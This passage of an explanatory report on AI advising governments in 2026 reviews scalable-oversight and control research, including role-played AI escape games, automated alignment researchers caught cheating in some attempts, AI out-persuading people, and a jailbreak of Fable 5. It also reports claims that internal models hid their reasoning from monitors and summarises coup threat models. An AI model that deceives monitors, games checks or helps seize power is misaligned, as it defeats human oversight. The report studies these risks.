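| Length of task completed half the time | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, added May 2026) | METR | Messy work, and any reliable reading above 16 hours |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, with Claude as rater | Speed and quality of the research |
| Pace of model improvement | About 1.9 times the earlier pace (October 2026) | METR, with Anthropic's data | Progress on hard-to-check tasks |
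| A whole research project | Agents closed 97% of a performance gap, against about 23% for two researchers (April 2026) | Anthropic | Choice of the problem |
| Choice of next research step | Better than the researcher's in 64% of cases (April 2026) | Anthropic, with Claude as judge | Moments when the researcher chose well |
| Business proposals | As plausible as those of experienced professionals | Studies cited in *Can AI Do Strategy?* | Whether the plans would succeed |
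| Simulated strategic contests | Models drawn into escalation (July 2026) | Mazarr | A human comparison and an agreed score |

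## Experiments in which AI systems check other AI systems

A minister who cannot test an AI adviser directly could have other AI systems check its advice. Researchers have tested such checking many times, almost always on questions whose answers they already know, such as exam questions and programming problems. They hide the answers from the checker and count its mistakes. Nobody could count mistakes this way for advice on a treaty, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how well AI systems would check it. Researchers call this field scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems by less capable people or AI systems.

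### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced an experiment in which a small model stands in for people and a larger one for superhuman AI. The small model answers a set of questions, making some mistakes, and researchers train the larger model on those answers. The larger model often ends up better than the small one, which it could not do by simply copying the small model's answers. The usual explanation is that the larger model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and even flawed answers are enough to bring it out.

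In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained large models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The large models averaged 75.1% accuracy at first, and their small teachers, which had already trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. The large models reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' answers and 86.3% when trained on correct answers instead, so the teachers' flawed answers produced about two-thirds of the gain that correct answers did. The large models improved most when they and their teachers made different mistakes.

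*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from smaller models made larger models better at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The Claude agents that outscored two human researchers in April 2026 were also working on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones, according to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues.

These results give some hope that people could train an adviser better than themselves. But a student can probably ignore scattered mistakes more easily than a mistake its teacher makes every time, and experts who grade strategic advice may well share a bias. The researchers also needed the correct answers to find out that the student had surpassed its teacher.

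### Debate before a judge who knows less

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument without help will recognise it when an opponent points it out. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues to the judge for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

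Early results, such as those in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), were encouraging. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the work to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. They found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, on every task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, however. In one 2024 experiment, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A minister who listens to one very capable adviser is in a similar position if the adviser is wrong.

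Later experiments suggest that debate helps only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems that a program could check. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In two pairings of models, neither condition held and debate had no effect. The judges in those pairings also checked far fewer claims themselves once a critic had spoken. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

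The judge's own ability also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people and AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people, especially those who began with less confidence. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but Claude Sonnet 4 showed no sign of improvement.

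*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average, but made stronger judges' results about 3% worse. A government would therefore need to know how good its judge was before choosing a format, and it has no reliable way to measure that on questions of strategy.

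### As the gap grows

An AI checker that works today may fail against next year's adviser. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast this happens by setting AI overseers against AI opponents in four games. One was a debate, and in another the overseer inspected a program for a planted flaw. The others were Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden opponent, and a role-played scenario in which a monitor tries to stop a company's AI from escaping.

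Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, which they took from a public leaderboard of AI models. Under this system, the probability that the lower-rated player wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)),

so a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Skill in a particular game may rise faster or slower than general ability, so they fitted a separate curve for each game and role. From these curves they calculated how often an overseer would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher.

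| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a planted flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The curves for debate are more encouraging, because judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters did not become noticeably better at winning. In the code game, by contrast, extra ability helped the system planting the flaw more than it helped the inspector.

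In the calculation, an overseer can work through intermediate systems, each vetting the next, much as Greenblatt's "Basin of Good Deference" requires. Every step must succeed, so if each of five steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, the whole chain has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). Smaller steps are individually safer, but more of them are needed. Engels and colleagues found that many small steps work best when the game favours the overseer, and a single step works best when the game favours the opponent.

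These percentages are extrapolations from simple games and assume that the steps in a chain are independent. The researchers also instructed one side to defeat oversight, which an honest adviser would not try to do. The 9.4% success rate in a role-played escape therefore does not estimate how often a checker would catch an honest mistake about a treaty. The more general finding, that checking usually gets harder as the gap widens, is more likely to carry over.

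### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A government could use several checkers instead of one. Suppose it has three, each of which wrongly approves 10% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, all three approve a bad plan only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they make the same errors, all three approve 10% of bad plans, the same as a single checker would. Testing each checker separately would not distinguish these cases, because its error rate is 10% in both.

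AI systems' errors partly overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies. Some wrong answers may be more tempting than others, and might mislead people too, but whatever the cause, a panel of AI checkers is likely to share errors.

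Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to remove this effect. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, if independent, be both right or both wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and complete agreement, their score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a refined version of this score that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account the probabilities that each model gives its answers.

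Goel and colleagues then asked AI judges to grade other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against the Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges tended to favour models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation. The researchers could not test whether similarity caused the favouritism, because they could not make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability.

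Kim and colleagues found that their AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. When a judge's own answer to a question is wrong, it marks the right answer wrong. An AI judge would therefore mark down a superhuman adviser for correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

Several groups have estimated how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent opinions, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5. Using different model families, instructions or training runs did not remove the judges' shared errors.

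*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, gives the formula. With *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent votes. Its 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6. Even so, the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors were less correlated between model families than within them, so adding a different family helped more than giving the same model new instructions.

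A correlation of 0.36 makes it much more likely that all three checkers will approve a bad plan. In the simplest model, the three act as a single checker on 36% of bad plans and err independently on the rest. They then all approve a bad plan 0.36 × 10% + 0.64 × 0.1%, or about 3.7%, of the time, compared with 0.1% if their errors were always independent.

| How the checkers' errors are related | Three checkers all approve a bad plan | Ten checkers all approve it |
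| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.1% | One in ten billion |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

In this model, three checkers cut the risk from 10% to 3.7%, and the next seven reduce it very little further. Other patterns of error with the same correlation would give different figures.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

AI systems could also repair an adviser's faults before it gives advice. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery, unsupported claims and hiding uncertainty. For each fault, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their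 results.

Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

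Models treated with the leading methods did better than untreated models on all ten faults when tested on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held in automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the AI researchers worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the result still depended on people choosing several good tests.

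For comparison, 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from made no difference. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150.

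The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates success. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score by three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Results on the unseen benchmark are better evidence that the methods worked, but they do not show how the methods compare with what people could do with as many attempts.

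Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to how developers might use such researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The two models were close in ability, so this is weak evidence about supervising a far more capable system.

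AI monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts. But the monitoring relied on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so the monitors may have missed cheating that the model tends to overlook, and the true rate could be higher.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can fix faults that people already know how to measure. There is no benchmark for whether an adviser weighs a rival's intentions correctly, so automated researchers would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues say their results may not generalise to such hard-to-supervise work. They also suggest that alignment research may progress more slowly than capabilities research when faults appear only after days of work, because each test would take so long.

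### Advisers who are hard to resist

Whatever the AI checkers conclude, a person still has to decide whether to take the advice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well people resist persuasion by an AI system. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and the AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In three of them, each listener rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again.

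The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved listeners a further 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

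AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied.

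In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. AI's effect on policy views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This decline is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but less so about a minister, who may sign a treaty the morning after talking to an AI.

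Starting with the correct answer may give people only limited protection against false AI arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false answers were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own view. People who were already confident in the correct answer resisted false arguments better. But participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

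Ministers may be harder to persuade than paid survey participants because they have staff, more time and a greater stake in the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their AI systems to persuade, which a government would not ask of an adviser. Still, the policy discussions in their study are closer to strategic advice than exam questions are, because neither side could settle the argument by looking up the answer. That a minister finds a case convincing is therefore weak evidence that it is sound. Slower and shorter answers might give ministers more time to check each claim.

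### Checking advice without an answer key

Shared errors would probably affect strategic advice too, because the models that answer exam questions alike would also be the ones advising on China. They might disagree more about strategy, where their training data contain many conflicting opinions. A government could measure how often the models disagreed, but not how often they were wrong together, since that requires knowing which answers are wrong. It would therefore not know which row of the table of checkers applied to its situation. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of situation, in which both people and AI systems miss systematic errors.

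Checking individual claims is easier to apply to these decisions than voting is. Suppose an adviser recommends offering China a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources. A second AI system writes a critique, and officials look up the facts the two systems dispute, such as whether an earlier agreement contained a similar guarantee. But officials cannot look up whether 20% is wiser than 40%. They have to judge that for themselves if the systems disagree, and even if the systems agree, officials do not know whether the agreement reflects good judgement or a shared mistake.

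## Who was given access to the most capable models in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the American government had to decide several times who could use the most capable models. They used AI to test safeguards and screen users' requests, but their announcements don't mention asking an AI system who should have access. As far as outsiders can tell, people made these decisions on their own judgement, sometimes within days.

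### A head start for defenders

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model.

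Differential access means giving a powerful capability to defenders before others can use it. It suits software because a flaw that a bank fixes in May is useless to a criminal who gets a strong model in December. Anthropic expected the head start to be short, estimating in June that many companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, according to Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*.

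The evidence for restricting Claude Mythos was fairly concrete. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, wrote Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to get attention, but companies that tested the model later confirmed its abilities, according to AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

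Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws. Its partners later reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that this figure comes from a survey of only some partners. It also counts discoveries rather than repairs, so it doesn't show how much safer the head start made anyone.

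Anthropic's first partners were mostly American companies. On 2 June, 56 days after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Some of these run hospitals, water systems or power grids. The first group included no such organisations, although attacks on them could be just as harmful.

Mythos Preview was also a general-purpose model, so by keeping it from the public, Anthropic withheld better programming help, and perhaps better advice, as well as a tool for finding flaws. This lasted 63 days, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model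 for public use*. Someone who wanted advice on a treaty could therefore get roughly the same help from either version.

iTnews also describes a restriction that Fable's users cannot see. If the model detects someone trying to build a competing frontier model, it becomes less useful to them without telling them. Help with AI research is the ability that would matter most in an intelligence explosion, and here a company was limiting it for its rivals.

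### A voluntary order and a sudden ban

In late May, President Trump postponed signing an order on the vetting of AI models because he worried that it could make America lose its technological lead. He signed a similar order less than two weeks later, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). An earlier draft had given the government 90 days to examine a model. The final order allowed up to 30 days after industry objected, PPC Land reported.

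The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

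The agencies had until 1 August, but the government intervened on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut everyone off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail, and officials had provided only verbal evidence.

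Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had "jailbroken" Fable 5, or got around its safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the demonstration attack.

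Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but it was not alone in doing so. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other publicly available models pose, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

The best defence of the ban is the economists' argument for keeping options open, because the government could later lift the ban but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid. If the Amazon researchers had found a way past all of Fable's cyber safeguards, even a few days' delay in imposing the ban might have been harmful.

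Even so, officials could have checked the most important fact by giving the same task to older models and comparing the results. Anyone could have done this, probably within hours. A rule requiring officials to make the comparison before acting would have been enough, without superhuman advice.

Anthropic later proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could discover the technique. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. If companies and officials had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have argued about that score before cutting off anyone's access.

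On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The public version therefore stayed offline longer than Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

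According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when it imposed the ban. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as quoted by Paubox.

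### Customers approved in Washington

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, but released it only to a small group of customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days earlier. O'Brien reported that about 20 customers had approval, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving customers one by one.

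OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI judged that Sol had not reached "Critical", the level of cyber ability it considers most dangerous. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI was still cautious because tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

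OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time using its own models to look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of request. This is a good use of AI to vet AI, because people can test any jailbreak the models find. The search helped OpenAI judge its safeguards, but it could not be used to decide which 20 customers should get access first.

OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The arrangement went beyond the voluntary framework in Trump's order, according to Quartz (2026). By 9 July, Quartz was reporting government approval for a wider launch, so the arrangement seems to have lasted about two weeks.

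On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun deciding which companies could use new models, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, one source thought that Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, would let the White House decide who could test or use the latest systems. A White House official denied that the government approved releases, saying that participation in testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models.

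Anonymous sources made both claims, and both may be largely true. A company can be legally free to ignore a request and still know that the government took a competitor's best models offline a month earlier. The order also invited developers to choose trusted partners together with the government. But CNBC's sources do not establish that officials had a veto over every customer.

In September, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at the Critical cyber level (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Other customers could use Astra without those capabilities.

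### Vetting the user

Each additional user makes theft or misuse more likely. In an example with invented numbers, suppose that each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance each month of letting an attacker in, and that these chances are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one breach in a month is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of letting attackers in, the chance that at least one does is about 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. A developer that wants to give thousands of defenders a dangerous capability must therefore choose users who are much less likely to let attackers in, or limit what an attacker could do with the access.

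Anthropic tried both in October, when it merged Project Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes it, security teams can apply for one of three tiers:

- Defense Access covers the investigation of attacks and vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days.
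- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations can apply, and a review may take weeks.
- Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the American government.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in the lower tiers by having it attempt ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. Without approved access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none and 34 succeeded (68%), about the same as with no safeguards. In the second tier, protection against this kind of misuse therefore depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic has chosen trustworthy organisations.

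In Anthropic's next release, the restrictions had little effect on the model's general ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted model and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research, the restricted model scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%. Vetted biologists and security teams can apply for access to the restricted version. This arrangement is much better than April's because it limits particular dangerous uses while giving almost everyone the same general adviser.

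Some governments still had trouble getting access. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA received Mythos 5 more than three months later, after long negotiations complicated by American export controls, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, but one person told Bloomberg that it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Without access, these bodies could not give their governments an independent assessment of the newest version.

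### Models that never leave the company

A company can also keep its strongest model entirely to itself. In November, more than two dozen people told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

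The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare models they are not allowed to use. But there is some public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. That is a reason for the company not to release such a model, but also not to trust its advice. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said, acknowledging part of the problem.

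It could also make seizing power easier. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who want to seize a country have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do the work of these soldiers and officials would remove this check.

Exclusive access would add to the danger. A company's leaders, or officials working with them, could use the strongest systems to plan the takeover, break into computer networks and influence the public. Their opponents would have to defend themselves with weaker systems, and might not recognise the threat in time because they might not know what the stronger ones could do. If the group also used its systems to build better ones, its advantage could grow while it prepared.

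The access decisions of 2026 did not come close to this. The Glasswing partners, some of them direct competitors, all had the same model, and no public evidence suggests that it could have replaced an army or a civil service. If models were much stronger, letting one government choose the customers would be more worrying, because it could leave out its domestic opponents. Keeping such a model internal would be more worrying still, because a few people might control it without anyone outside knowing how capable it was.

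As written, Trump's order would do little about that case. It counts the government's 30 days of early access back from the date when a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, and a model the developer never plans to share has no such date. Developers could still voluntarily ask the government to assess a model under development.

The case for restriction is therefore strongest for narrow abilities that help attackers, such as building working cyberattacks. It is much weaker for planning, research and general advice, which the public, courts and legislatures would need to understand and resist an abuse of power. But a model that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at the other. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws to its general understanding of complex software. Fable's classifiers show that a developer can, to some extent, restrict the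 dangerous abilities and leave the others available, provided that the model is safe enough to release.

### Objections to restricted access

Supporters of open models would go further and publish the weights, so that no company or government could monopolise a model or take it away. They can point out that the June ban kept Fable from defenders even though a rival model, Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. On 17 July, Moonshot presented Kimi K3 and claimed it came close to Fable and GPT-5.6. If competitors catch up this quickly, restricting an American model protects people only briefly.

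But publishing a model's weights is much harder to reverse than any of the decisions described here. Anthropic could take Fable offline within hours and later return it with a better classifier. A developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and those people can remove the safeguards. Quick imitation also protects less against a monopoly in a fast takeoff, when a two-month lead could be worth a year or more of ordinary progress.

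The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects that the executive branch can take a model off the market without meeting any published standard or explaining itself, and that the company cannot appeal. A president could use this power to punish a company for its politics and give safety as the reason. Cato also doubts that agreements with the government are voluntary if companies fear punishment for refusing. It cites Emil Michael, vice-chair of a White House task force on AI, who said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not cooperate.

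Critics with different politics made similar complaints. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that political appointees were deciding access company by company, without a law or oversight. The free-speech group FIRE complained that nobody knew what factors officials were using, according to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026).

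Cato slightly overstates the problem when it says that companies cannot turn to the courts. Anthropic had already sued after the Pentagon designated it a national security risk in a separate dispute, and that case was still in progress in June. But a lawsuit over access to models may be too slow to help. The June ban lasted 18 days, and a company about to release a model has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

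The objection is persuasive because it holds even if the government was right about the danger. Officials who make excellent decisions should still have to give reasons, since otherwise nobody can tell those decisions from bad ones. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Cato would probably worry about how much power such a law gave the government, but both want officials to set rules in advance and follow them.

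### What lasted

The first version of each restriction was mostly short-lived.

| Decision | Who decided | Main evidence | How long the first version lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview only for about 50 organisations | Anthropic | Thousands of flaws that the model had found | 56 days, until the large expansion |
| No foreign access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | 18 days |
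| GPT-5.6 Sol only for about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the government's request | Sol's abilities and uncertainty about its uses | About two weeks |
| Three tiers of cyber access | Anthropic, with the government reviewing the top tier | Experience with Glasswing and tests of the safeguards | Still in use for Mythos 5.2 |

Some of the methods outlasted the restrictions. Before April, Anthropic had no large programme for giving its strongest model to selected defenders. By October it had a permanent application process, and existing Glasswing members could move into the top tier without new approval for the models they already used. Organisations that got in early therefore kept an advantage over later applicants. The government had also gained a regular role in choosing users, at least for the top tier. Anthropic announced this role openly, which makes it firmer evidence of the government's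 influence than CNBC's anonymous sources.

The ban may be the more important precedent. It was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government lifted the ban but kept the power to impose another. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Other companies now have to plan for the chance that officials will withdraw a product days after its release.

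The access decisions of 2026 can still be reversed. Congress could pass a law on access, a later president could drop the practice, and Anthropic could change its tiers next month. The decisions are good evidence that people had to make important choices about access before AI could advise them, but only weak evidence that those choices would bind people who had better advice later. Reversing them may become harder as companies plan releases around government review and agencies come to expect first access.

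## Decisions on compute, pace and institutions in 2025 and 2026

The decisions on compute, pace and institutions in 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how easy they are to reverse. A developer can restore access to a model within hours, but may need years to get out of a data centre contract and may never undo a change of ownership.

### Dividing the chips

A developer divides a limited number of chips between building stronger models, safety work and serving customers. This division will matter more if AI systems take over AI research, because the chips will then run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. A developer that gives safety 5% of its chips during an intelligence explosion will also give it roughly 5% of its AI workforce.

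In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team, which would use it over four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The promise did not cover compute that OpenAI bought later. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of its 2023 supply is only about 2% of its 2025 supply.

Within a year, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

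Later figures are sparse. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. The estimate has no separate figure for safety. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, which is about seven hours of work for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Without a figure for OpenAI's total compute, nobody can tell whether this was a large share of it. A small share doesn't always mean poor research, since the Claude agents that outscored two human researchers used little compute.

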